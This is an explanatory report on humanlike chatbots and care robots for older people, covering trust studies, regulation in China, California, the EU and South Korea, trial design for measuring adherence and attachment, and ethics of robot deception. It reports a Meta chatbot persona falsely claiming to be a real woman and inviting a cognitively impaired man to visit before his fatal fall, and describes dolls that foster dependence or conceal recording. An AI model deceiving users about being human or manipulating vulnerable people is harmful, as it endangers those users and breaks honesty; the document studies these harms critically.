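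*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) tested whether people notice such mistakes. The study showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. Participants trusted the inaccurate replies less than the accurate ones, by two points on a seven-point scale. But 36 per cent thought an inaccurate reply about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate, and 27 per cent thought the same of an inaccurate reply about chest pain. Another 31 per cent were unsure about the chest pain reply.

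It made little difference whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative, perhaps because people generally found it confident either way. Disclaimers such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" had inconsistent effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Trust did not vary detectably with age, but only 19 participants were 55 or older. No clinician checked which replies were accurate, and the replies differed in several ways at once, so the study gives only a rough idea of the effects of tone and disclaimers.

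Some people say they would accept less accuracy in exchange for a more humanlike manner. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 Americans whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because ChatGPT is humanlike, despite incorrect or misleading information. Agreement on a five-point scale averaged 3.5 among people who used both services daily and 2.7 among those who used only Google daily. Daily use of ChatGPT may have made people more tolerant of errors, or people who were already more tolerant may have been more likely to start using it. Respondents might also answer differently if asked about their heart medication.

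### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", one of Meta's AI personas. The conversation became romantic, and the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York.

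In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and set out to meet her, although his wife tried to stop him. While hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

He might have fallen on any other journey, but he made this one because he believed the chatbot. Its warmth helped mislead him, but so did its claims to be human and to have feelings for him, and its suggestion of a meeting that could never happen. The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, the kind of disclosure some laws now require, but he still believed he was talking to a woman.

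We cannot tell from one death how often such things happen without knowing how many people with cognitive impairment talk to chatbots like this one and how many of them come to harm. None of the trust experiments described here were designed to study people with cognitive impairment, so their results may understate the danger for someone who cannot reliably tell a chatbot's persona from a real person. A care provider can keep a friendly voice and still reduce that danger by making sure the chatbot never claims to be human or invites anyone to meet it.

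## Laws on humanlike AI for older people and patients

Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a chatbot despite a notice that it was AI. Besides stopping AI from hiding that it is a machine, some laws stop it from posing as a clinician, imitating a relative or encouraging dependence. China, California and the European Union each restrict a different mix of these practices. None of the rules compared here, all in force by December 2026, bans giving AI a face, a warm voice or a first name in itself.

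### China dropped its ban on imitating older people's relatives

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, sought public comments on draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. A full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows what changed for older users.

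| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact or guardian | Required when older people and minors register | Required from users of any age |
| Alerting the contact | When an older person's life, health or property is in danger | When any user faces a clear threat to life or health, or a major financial loss |
| Imitating relatives | Banned for older users | "Virtual relatives" banned for minors only |
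| User who threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider must step in, for example by offering help |
| Other help for older users | Access to psychological or emergency help | Guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings, prompt answers to questions |

The emergency contact provision therefore remains and now covers everyone, while the ban on imitating relatives now covers children instead of older people. The rules include no reason for this, but one likely explanation is that the government wants companion services for older people. Both versions encourage such services, and an official quoted by China Daily named companionship for the elderly as a growing use of the technology. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half of them have no children living at home, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

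The scope of the original ban is unclear. It would surely have covered a chatbot that copied a dead husband's voice, but it might not have covered a doll that plays a grandchild the user never had, because the draft referred to the older user's own relatives.

The human takeover also drew criticism before it was dropped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private.

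### China's rules on dependence

The final rules bar providers from pandering to users so much that users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers may not aim to replace social contact. They must tell users they are dealing with AI, and repeat this prominently if a user seems too dependent. They must stop the service when the user asks, without prolonging the conversation. A doll programmed to beg its owner not to switch it off would probably break the rules.

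After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time. This would do little for the typical owner of a care robot, because someone who chats to a doll for a few minutes at a time would never hear the reminder. In the month-long British trial, short daily sessions were enough for attachment to grow.

The fines are small, up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms somebody's life or health. But regulators can also suspend a service, and large companies went further than the rules required. Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two biggest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-built characters around the day the rules took effect, with ten days' notice. The rules do not ban such characters for adults. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners, a loss like the one some Korean users felt when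 a doll went away.

The companies had reason to be cautious, because the rules do not define "emotional interaction". In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, Dong and Wang (2026) warn that this vagueness could bring low-risk services under strict supervision and raise companies' costs. They also criticise the use of age as the only test of vulnerability, which gives special protection to a healthy 75-year-old but not to a 50-year-old with a brain injury. They propose extending this protection to people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems, and assessing users' risk before they can open highly immersive features. These assessments would need safeguards because they would require sensitive information about a person's mind.

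### South Korea pays for a similar role

China's draft rules might have banned Hyodol, the grandchild doll that South Korean local governments hand out, depending on how officials interpreted the draft's reference to relatives. Under the final rules, a Chinese company could offer the same doll to older people in the same family role. The company would have to identify the doll as AI. Unless another law allowed the sharing, it would also need the user's explicit consent before giving conversation data to outsiders, who could include the welfare staff who follow the doll's check-ins.

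The doll's neediness is a harder case. "I waited for you all day" could encourage dependence, but the Chinese wording seems to apply only if the user's real relationships are also damaged. A regulator would need evidence that owners see less of their families, and that evidence is still missing.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI, but it does not forbid the product from playing a family member. So in practice, the local governments that buy the dolls have more influence over what the dolls say than the law does. They could ask for a less needy version in their next contract.

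### California: false clinicians

California's AB 489 deals with AI that poses as a health professional. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies existing bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase in the advertising or the product itself that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) states that each use counts as a separate violation and that the licensing boards can seek a court order to stop it.

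Calling a reminder robot "Nurse Mary" would risk breaking the law, but calling it "Mary" would not. An exercise robot can call itself a coach but not a physical therapist. It is less clear whether the law covers appearance. The statute refers to words and letters, but the California Board of Psychology, in *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, interprets it as also covering "other representations" that could lead a consumer to believe a licensed professional is involved. Under that interpretation, a white coat or a hospital uniform, like the one on the avatar that Boumans and colleagues tested, could also break the law.

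The California Medical Association and a union of health workers sponsored this law, arguing that AI can misdiagnose patients and put them off proven treatments. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists no opposition. The California Retired Teachers Association is the only listed supporter that represents retired people. The board's staff thought the law partly redundant, because California already prohibited the same conduct where it involved practising medicine.

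Under an older California rule, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their care must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

### California: companion chatbots

SB 243, also in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law defines these as AI systems that respond adaptively in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a company can't avoid the law by describing a conversational robot as an exercise aid.

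The California Legislature's *CA SB243* exempts a stand-alone smart speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions. The speaker that adjusted insulin doses would probably qualify, but a doll that says it loves its owner would not. The early Hyodol might fall outside the law altogether because its recorded lines were not adaptive, even if its users were fond of it.

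Operators must say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Other duties, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, apply only to users known to be minors. The law has no provisions specific to older people.

An earlier version of the bill, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in July 2025, included a duty to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and attempts to increase engagement, but the enacted law omits it. At least on paper, an adult in California therefore has less protection than an adult in China against a chatbot that fosters dependence.

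However, users in California can sue. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* puts the damages at the greater of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, and warns of substantial risk for companies whose chatbots do more than customer service or technical support. A small firm might respond by removing friendly conversation from a reminder robot. The evidence on adherence so far suggests that patients might then enjoy the robot less but probably wouldn't lose much health benefit.

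New York's law is narrower than SB 243 in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's definition refers to keeping a user's history and starting conversations unprompted, while SB 243's does not. Many care robots do both, since reminders are of little use if the patient has to speak first.

### European Union: disclosure and exploitation

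Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. This duty does not apply where that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying several other parts of the Act, including a related duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on sale, but not this duty.

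The exception probably covers a plastic robot in the kitchen, but it would not cover a natural-sounding voice that phones a patient about her tablets. Under the Act's preamble, companies should consider the needs of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability when a system is meant for them, so the exception may not apply if an engineer would easily recognise the system as AI but a person with dementia might not.

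Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems whose purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A doll that repeatedly reminds its owner to take the right pill would not meet that test, but one that told a lonely man with dementia it would leave unless he paid for upgrades might, if he lost enough money. The preamble also protects lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards.

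Article 5 might not cover a death like Wongbandue's. The harm was significant, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited his impairment, and it may have flirted with every user in the same way.

### Which machines the laws reach

The table applies these rules to a robot that gives fixed reminders, an exercise coach that chats through a language model, and a ChatGPT doll that plays a grandchild. Its entries are interpretations of the legal texts, since no court appears to have ruled on such a device.

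| Rule | Reminder robot | Chatty exercise coach | Grandchild doll |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2026 rules | Probably not covered | Covered if it offers continuing emotional support | Covered, but the family role is allowed for adults |
| California AB 489 | Only if it implies a licence | Only if it implies a licence | Only if it implies a licence |
| California SB 243 | Probably not covered | Probably covered if it builds a relationship | Covered |
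| EU Article 50 | Notice needed if it counts as AI and this isn't obvious | Notice needed unless obvious | Notice needed unless obvious |
| EU Article 5 | Only if it exploits a vulnerability and risks significant harm | Same | Same |

The robotic seal PARO falls outside most of these rules because it neither speaks nor imitates a person. Dong and Wang would bring AI pets under China's rules, which makes sense if the concern is attachment, since people can grow attached to a machine that doesn't speak.

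### Does telling people "this is an AI" change anything?

A notice that AI is involved can lower trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI than when it named only a human doctor. Because the advice was identical, the label did not help people tell good advice from bad. Such a label could reduce over-reliance on a poor system, but it could also put patients off a good one.

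An AI label can also make a reply less comforting. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from AI.

Both experiments tested how people respond when they learn that AI wrote something they might otherwise credit to a human. Most users of care robots already know they are using a machine, so a notice should affect them less. That may be one reason disclaimers had no consistent effect in Denecke and Gabarron's study of chatbot replies.

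A notice seems less likely to prevent attachment. Hyodol's owners knew it was a doll but still knitted hats for it, and the Chinese users who mourned their characters had built them themselves. These cases don't prove that reminders are useless, because nobody knows how attached the same people would have become without any. No trial appears to have compared older people's attachment to the same companion with and without regular reminders.

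A single notice at the start is especially weak protection for people with dementia, because they may forget or not understand it. Repeating it would help some of them but could distress others, such as a woman who is calm because she believes a doll is a child.

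## How to measure benefit and harm

A regulator can act against a doll that damages its owner's relationships only if somebody has measured the damage, and few studies of care machines try to. Most test for benefits, usually over a short period. Shu and colleagues reviewed 83 studies, of which 40 concerned health management and education, such as help with taking medicine, and 37 concerned mental health. Only six concerned physical function, and none of these was among the review's 22 randomised trials. Only two experiments in the review did not report the benefit they tested for. These results may overstate the benefits, because Shu and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality and researchers are less likely to publish failures.

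*Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies published up to April 2025. The robots' most common functions were social interaction (23 studies) and cognitive training (15). Only four studies were randomised trials, and 34 had 25 participants or fewer. Of the 55 studies that reported their duration, four lasted more than 24 weeks. Thirty lasted a week or less, which is very little time to judge a machine that may remind somebody to take pills for the rest of their life.

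### Four ways to count doses

Researchers can ask patients about missed doses, count leftover pills, check pharmacy refills or fit a sensor to the bottle or inhaler. Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao (2025), in *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases*, examined 314 recent studies, of which 72 per cent used questionnaires, 22 per cent refill records and about 6 per cent electronic monitoring.

Two formulas are common:

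Doses taken = (doses prescribed − doses missed) ÷ doses prescribed × 100%

Proportion of days covered = days with medicine available ÷ days in the period × 100%

Adherence calculated from missed doses is only as accurate as the count of those doses. In *Predicting viral load suppression by self-reported adherence, pharmacy refill counts*, for example, nurses in Tanzania asked HIV patients how many pills they had missed in the past month. Adherence calculated from pharmacy records shows whether patients had medicine to take, but not whether they took it. *Statin adherence improves with age and subsequent treatment sequences* gives the usual rule for early refills, which counts the new supply from the day after the old one should run out and caps total adherence at 100 per cent.

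Suppose Mary has to take two pills a day for 90 days, 180 pills in all. She collects three 30-day supplies on time and takes every morning pill, but only 27 of the 90 evening pills. She tells the nurse that she missed about six pills last month. Before her final visit, she is embarrassed by her 63 leftover pills and throws 36 of them away.

| Method | Calculation | Mary's adherence |
|---|---|---|
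| Pills she swallowed | 117 ÷ 180 | 65% |
| Sensor, if she opens the bottle once per pill | 117 ÷ 180 | 65% |
| Pill count | (180 − 27) ÷ 180 | 85% |
| Her own report for the last 30 days | (60 − 6) ÷ 60 | 90% |
| Proportion of days covered | 90 ÷ 90 | 100% |

Gaps this wide occur among real patients. Hesso, Nabhani-Gebara and Kayyali (2023), in *Objective Assessment of Adherence and Inhaler Technique among Asthma and COPD Patients*, fitted 18 patients' inhalers with a device that recorded the sound and time of each use. The patients should have taken 1,080 doses in a month, and the inhalers' counters showed 1,072. But many patients had missed doses and kept using the inhaler after the month ended. Within the 30 days they attempted 830 doses, and only 396 of those, or 37 per cent of the doses expected, were free of mistakes such as failing to load the medicine. A robot could therefore get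 every patient to pick up an inhaler on time without getting much more medicine into their lungs.

Patients also tamper with dose counts. *The Effect of Connected "Smart" Inhalers on Medication Adherence* reports 53 occasions, in a trial of 110 participants, when someone fired a preventer inhaler at least ten times in one day. A quarter of these occasions fell on the day of a clinic visit. Some of these patients may have felt ill, but others were probably emptying the inhaler to look conscientious.

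Self-reports usually overstate adherence. In one study covered by Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao, 89 per cent of patients counted as adherent by questionnaire but only 34 per cent by electronic monitoring. In another, however, 70 per cent of asthma patients counted as adherent by electronic monitoring and only 38 per cent by questionnaire, which had a strict cut-off. Percentages from different methods are therefore hard to compare, and a trial should report the share of prescribed doses taken as well as how many patients met a threshold.

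Self-report is a particularly poor way to test whether a friendly machine improves adherence. If a warm robot makes patients want to please it, they may exaggerate how many pills they took, and warmth will seem to improve adherence even if nobody took more pills. The robot's log has the same weakness, because a patient can press "taken" without swallowing the pill. Yet *Impact of mHealth on Medication Adherence in Older Adults with Chronic Diseases*, a 2026 review of eight studies of phone and tablet programmes, found that self-report scales were the most common measure.

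The best main measure of adherence is a separate sensor on the bottle or inhaler, identical in every group. People may take more medicine because they know they are being monitored, but this should happen in all groups. Refill records are cheap enough to use for following the same patients for years afterwards, and questionnaires can help explain why people missed doses.

### Separating the body from the talk

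Even a perfect measure of adherence cannot show which feature of a robot changed adherence. The 2026 review *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* suggests that physical robots may reduce loneliness somewhat more than other agents do, but could not establish which features make people feel they have company.

A factorial trial, which tests two or more features in every combination, could separate the effect of a robot's body from the effect of friendliness. Researchers would randomly give each patient either a tablet computer or a robot, with either plain or relational talk, making four groups. Comparing everyone who had a robot with everyone who had a tablet would show the effect of the body, and comparing everyone who heard relational talk with everyone who heard plain talk would show the effect of friendliness.

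Everything else should be the same. All four devices would speak aloud in the same voice and give the same reminders at the same times. The plain version might say, "Your eight o'clock pill is due. You took 13 of 14 doses last week." The relational version would add "Good morning, Mary" and "Well done!" but no information. A nurse would phone any patient who missed three doses in a row, whichever device they had. In the New Zealand lung trial, only patients with a robot got these calls. Researchers should still count the calls, because a device that prevents missed doses will also lead to fewer calls.

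Patients will know whether they have a robot, but they need not know which result the researchers hope for. In their Japanese trial, Murayama and Takase sensibly used recruitment flyers that invited people to talk with a robot every day and did not emphasise loneliness.

The factorial trial also needs to check that patients noticed the difference between the versions. If they didn't, equal adherence would not show whether humanlikeness works. After two weeks, researchers could ask patients whether the device used their name and how much it felt like company. In *Likable or Intelligent?* (Neef and Richert, 2025), 23 older adults used either the humanoid robot Pepper or Charlotte, a cartoon woman on a screen, at home for eight weeks. Both devices asked the same health questions, and users rated them about equally humanlike. The participants had chosen their own device, so the comparison is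 weak, but it shows that a robot body does not guarantee a more humanlike impression.

### How many people a trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

Patients per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

This gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of size *d* at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

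| Effect to detect (*d*) | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 393 |

The lung trial reported an effect size of 0.68, and a trial would need about 34 patients per group to detect an effect that large. But the robot's face and voice probably contributed only part of it, so 0.3 is a safer assumption. Given how much adherence varied between the lung patients, an effect of 0.3 would raise adherence by about ten percentage points, which would be well worth having.

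The factorial trial would then need 174 people with a robot and 174 with a tablet computer, or 87 in each of its four groups. The same 348 people would also provide the comparison between relational and plain talk, whereas two separate trials would need 696. To allow for a fifth of participants leaving without usable data, researchers should recruit 435.

Testing whether relational talk works better from a robot than from a tablet computer is much harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would then require about four times as many people, or nearly 1,400, so most teams could only explore the question.

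Many existing studies are far too small to measure benefit or harm reliably. A trial that splits 25 people into two groups can reliably detect only effects larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, so the robot may work even if the result is not significant. A significant result probably overestimates the effect, because only an unusually large difference could have reached significance.

### After the novelty wears off

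People often respond more positively to a robot because it is new, a pattern that *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* calls the novelty effect. This effect can fade quickly. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot prompted people to take active breaks from sitting, and fewer of them stood up immediately in the second session than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have felt less need to be polite to a robot they already knew.

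Nobody knows how long a trial must last to get past this stage. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cautions that even ten sessions over five weeks may not have been enough. In Neef and Richert's study, average ratings of both devices fell over eight weeks, but not significantly. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* cites a study of the Korean doll Hyodol in which depression had improved at three months, but the improvement was gone by six months.

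A trial of a medication robot should run for at least six months and report adherence week by week. The main result could be adherence over the last three months. If adherence falls in every group, people may just be tired of their treatment. If the robot's advantage over a comparison tablet computer shrinks, it is more likely that the robot's novelty is wearing off.

The choice of control group affects how long a trial can compare its groups. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* reports that the control group in the Japanese trial received the robot after four weeks, which was fair to the lonely volunteers but ended the comparison. When everyone gets a useful device on the first day, as in the factorial trial, the comparison can continue without making anyone wait.

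### Planting harmless mistakes

To measure over-reliance, researchers must know when the machine is wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant errors deliberately. For example, the device might ask a patient to fill in a weekly form that she already completed that morning. Filling it in again is harmless, but it resembles taking a second pill because a robot repeated its reminder. The planted errors should never involve a real dose.

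Patients would agree beforehand that the device might make occasional harmless mistakes, and researchers would explain them at the end. The trial should also record how often patients follow correct requests, because a friendlier device may make them more likely to follow both correct and mistaken ones. The mistakes should come late in the trial, since a patient who spots one may trust the device less afterwards.

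People are probably less careful with a form than with insulin, so the test is better for finding which version makes patients less critical than for predicting how many would take a wrong dose. Researchers also need to record the mistakes devices make by accident. Cui and colleagues found reports of medication errors, false weather alerts and robots that switched themselves on at night.

### Taking the robot away

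The most direct way to test attachment is to remove the machine and measure what changes. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already used a social robot at home. Randomly chosen families kept the robot for eight weeks, while the others gave it up. Children who kept it became less anxious, but those who gave it up improved more in motivation to socialise, understanding of emotions and empathy towards others.

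The parents may have played with their children more once the robot was gone, but the researchers did not log how families spent their time. The results also can't be applied to older people. *Beyond Usability* (2026) suggests that success for vulnerable users may mean "the system's ability to become unnecessary". That is a good aim for a child learning social skills, but an 85-year-old with failing memory may need reminders for life.

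The method is still useful. After six months, researchers could remove the device for two weeks from half of each group, chosen at random, and provide a pillbox with an alarm so that nobody loses their reminders. They would record whether people asked for the device back, how distressed they were and whether they kept taking their pills. People miss useful gadgets too, so researchers would need to compare the distress of losing a friendly robot with the distress of losing a plain tablet computer. Anyone who became very upset could have the device back at once, and researchers would count that as a result, along with any refusal to hand the device over.

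### Visits, calls and people who quit

A machine might reduce human contact without anyone noticing, so researchers should count visits and phone calls before it arrives and throughout the trial. Care homes can use their visitor books, and people at home can keep a diary or share their call records. Researchers should count calls from nurses and relatives separately, because a robot that triggers many staff calls could otherwise keep the total high after a daughter has stopped ringing. It also helps to note who made each call, because it matters whether the user or their friends stopped phoning.

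Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, perhaps two fewer family visits a month, and recruit enough people to detect it.

People who refuse or return the device, like those who left the robot group early in the Frida trial, are also part of the result. Cui and colleagues mention a study in which participants withdrew after adverse psychological reactions. Trials should report how many people declined the device, how many returned it and why, and ask those who left to rate it. A sensor on the pill bottle can stay in place after the robot is gone, so that people who dislike robots still count towards their assigned group's average.

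Average adherence also depends on whether researchers average over visits or over participants. In the trials described in *Summary Measures of Adherence Using Pill Counts in Two HIV Prevention Trials*, people who attended more visits took more of their pills. Averaging over visits gave these people more weight, so it produced a higher estimate of adherence than averaging over participants.

### Scales for humanlikeness, trust and loneliness

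With the Godspeed questionnaire, one of the most common tools in robot research, people rate a machine on scales between opposite words, such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent". It has separate sets of items for humanlikeness, liveliness, likeability, intelligence and safety. It is reasonable for checking whether two versions of a robot seem different, but it records impressions and doesn't measure health. Some items also confuse people. Neef and Richert left out the safety items because participants could not tell which moment the questions referred to.

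Trust scales do not show whether people's trust in a system matches its reliability. On a well-known scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, people rate 12 statements, including whether a system is reliable or deceptive. Researchers who use these scales therefore also need to test how people respond to right and wrong advice.

The Hyodol study and the Japanese trial both measured loneliness mainly with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its full version has 20 questions about how often people feel, for example, that they lack companionship or have people to talk to. The scale is well established, but its scores can be ambiguous when someone has a companion robot. Someone who thinks of a doll as one of the people she can talk to may score as less lonely even if nobody visits her more often. Her relief may be real, but researchers would have to count visits to see that her contact with people had not changed.

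All of these questionnaires may be unreliable for people with more than mild dementia, who may not remember how often they felt lonely in recent weeks or be able to judge abstract pairs of words. Murayama and Takase excluded people with cognitive impairment, so their result does not apply to this group. Yet 27 of the 59 humanoid robot studies included people with cognitive impairment.

Simple questions about the present, such as "Are you enjoying this?", may work for some residents. For others, researchers have to rely on observation, which has its own bias. In *Older Adults’ Engagement and Mood During Robot-Assisted Group Activities in Nursing Homes*, observers agreed less about negative feelings such as shame and fear than about most other emotions. An observer may therefore notice that a robot makes a resident smile but miss that it frightens her. Actions such as pushing the robot away,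 leaving the room or asking staff to remove it are easier to count. Relatives who know how a resident normally shows fear can also help.

### Engagement, satisfaction and comfort

Researchers often measure engagement and satisfaction, partly because they are easy to measure. Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025), in *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, placed robots in older people's homes in three countries for two to six weeks. They interviewed 90 older adults and caregivers and asked the older adults to rate the robot's usability, persuasiveness and other qualities. Users wanted robots to be more interactive and personal. This finding is useful to designers, but the study did not test whether such a robot would make anyone healthier.

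A good medication reminder may need only ten seconds of attention a day, so low engagement can mean it works well. High engagement can mean that a user enjoys the robot or has nobody else to talk to. Satisfaction scores leave out people who have sent the robot back.

But comfort can be a legitimate goal in itself. Nobody expects a care home's garden or choir to lower blood pressure.

Researchers who want to provide comfort should declare it as their main outcome before the trial begins, along with how they will measure it and how much improvement would matter. Otherwise they can set out to improve adherence, fail, and then search their other results for one that improved by chance. A trial of comfort also needs a plainer comparator, such as the switched-off seal. It needs the same counts of distress and visits too, because a resident can enjoy a robot every day while her family visits less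 often.

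## How much social presence is justified

A trial can show that a robot calms a care-home resident, but not whether it is right to calm her with a machine that she believes loves her. The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow argue in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that it is wrong, and conclude that using robots for emotional care and companionship will be unethical for the foreseeable future. Later writers on care robots still respond to their paper.

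### The case against a comforting illusion

Their main argument has four steps:

1. Robots cannot care about anyone. They can only imitate care.
2. People who feel cared for by a robot, and benefit from the feeling, have therefore mistaken it for something it is not, consciously or unconsciously.
3. People want to be loved, not just to believe that they are, so a comforting mistake doesn't make their lives go better.
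4. To encourage the mistake on purpose, even for someone's happiness, is to treat that person as an object to manipulate.

The claim about comforting mistakes draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you convincing experiences of a much better life. Most people would refuse to live in it because they want real friends, not the experience of having friends. The last step comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must respect people as ends in themselves. Sparrow and Sparrow add, "We have a duty to see the world as it is", though they call failing to do so a minor fault.

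Nozick's experience machine is a better argument against replacing a whole life with an illusion than against owning a doll. A woman who spends twenty minutes a day with a doll still has the rest of the day for friends, if she has any. People's refusal to enter the machine shows that they want more than pleasant feelings, not that pleasant feelings are worthless. If a frightened man calms down with a robotic seal on his lap, his fear has really gone, whatever he believes about the seal.

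### People who know they are pretending

The argument that humanlike machines deceive their users is weakest for people like the owners of the Korean doll Hyodol, who knew they were pretending. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) suggests that such users willingly suspend disbelief, as people do at a play. It also describes an 84-year-old man who talked far more to his children after he got a robotic dog, because it gave them something to talk about. He didn't need to believe anything false about the dog to benefit.

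Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote, they accept that people may enjoy a robot without any delusion, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window, which is pleasant but won't improve anyone's life much or for long, and is a poor substitute for human contact. They may be right about the size of the benefit, since controlled trials of companion robots have found small effects on loneliness at best. But a small benefit doesn't make it unethical to give someone a robot, just as it isn't unethical to give an old man a room with a view.

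They could also say the mistake is unconscious. A user may insist that "it's only a doll" and still respond to it as though it cared. This claim is hard to test. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* describes a reply by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who argue that humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions directly, without any belief about what the machine feels. People cry at films in much the same way.

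Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such illusions to stage magic. The comparison holds as long as the user knows there is a trick. But a magician's show ends after an hour or two, whereas a companion robot may perform every day for years to someone whose memory is failing.

### Fake feelings and hidden microphones

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, for example by exaggerating an illness to sell them treatment. It can suggest that it has a feeling or ability that it lacks. Or it can hide an ability it has, as when it turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

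He doubts that it is usually deceptive for a robot to show feelings. We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge whether a partner loves us by how they behave. He thinks we should judge robots the same way, and treat their care as genuine if their caring behaviour is complete and consistent enough. This would undermine the first step of Sparrow and Sparrow's argument. They think real care requires a being that can itself suffer and die, which is why a friend's tears mean something.

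The dispute is partly about whether knowing how a machine produces its words should count as evidence. When a doll says "I waited for you all day", we know that somebody wrote the line. If it says this to someone who has been gone for five minutes, it also fails Danaher's own test of consistency. Current care robots fall far short of the rich behaviour his argument requires, so Sparrow and Sparrow's first step seems to hold for now.

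Danaher is more convincing when he argues that hiding a robot's abilities is the most serious kind of deception and a form of betrayal. Most people seem to agree. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports on a study in which 498 people disapproved most of robots that concealed what they could do and were more accepting of lies that spared someone's feelings.

He recommends asking whose purposes a robot serves. Suppose a doll tells its owner that it missed her, then asks how she slept and sends the answer to a welfare office. If nobody has told her that her answer goes there, the innocent-sounding question about her sleep is a more serious deception than the claim to have missed her. Consent to a care robot should therefore start with knowing who can see and hear what it records.

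### When someone cannot keep up the pretence

A person with moderate dementia may not be able to keep in mind that a robotic seal is a machine. Observers can't easily tell, because a resident who strokes the seal and talks to it may be mistaken, playing, or unsure. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found too little evidence to say which features of a robot deceive people with dementia.

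Researchers define deception differently. Some of the definitions Wang and colleagues discuss cover any robot that suggests it has feelings, which would include nearly every companion robot. Another covers only robots whose design leads someone to believe they are real people or animals. A resident who says "I know he's not real, but he likes me" would be deceived under the broad definitions but not under the narrow one.

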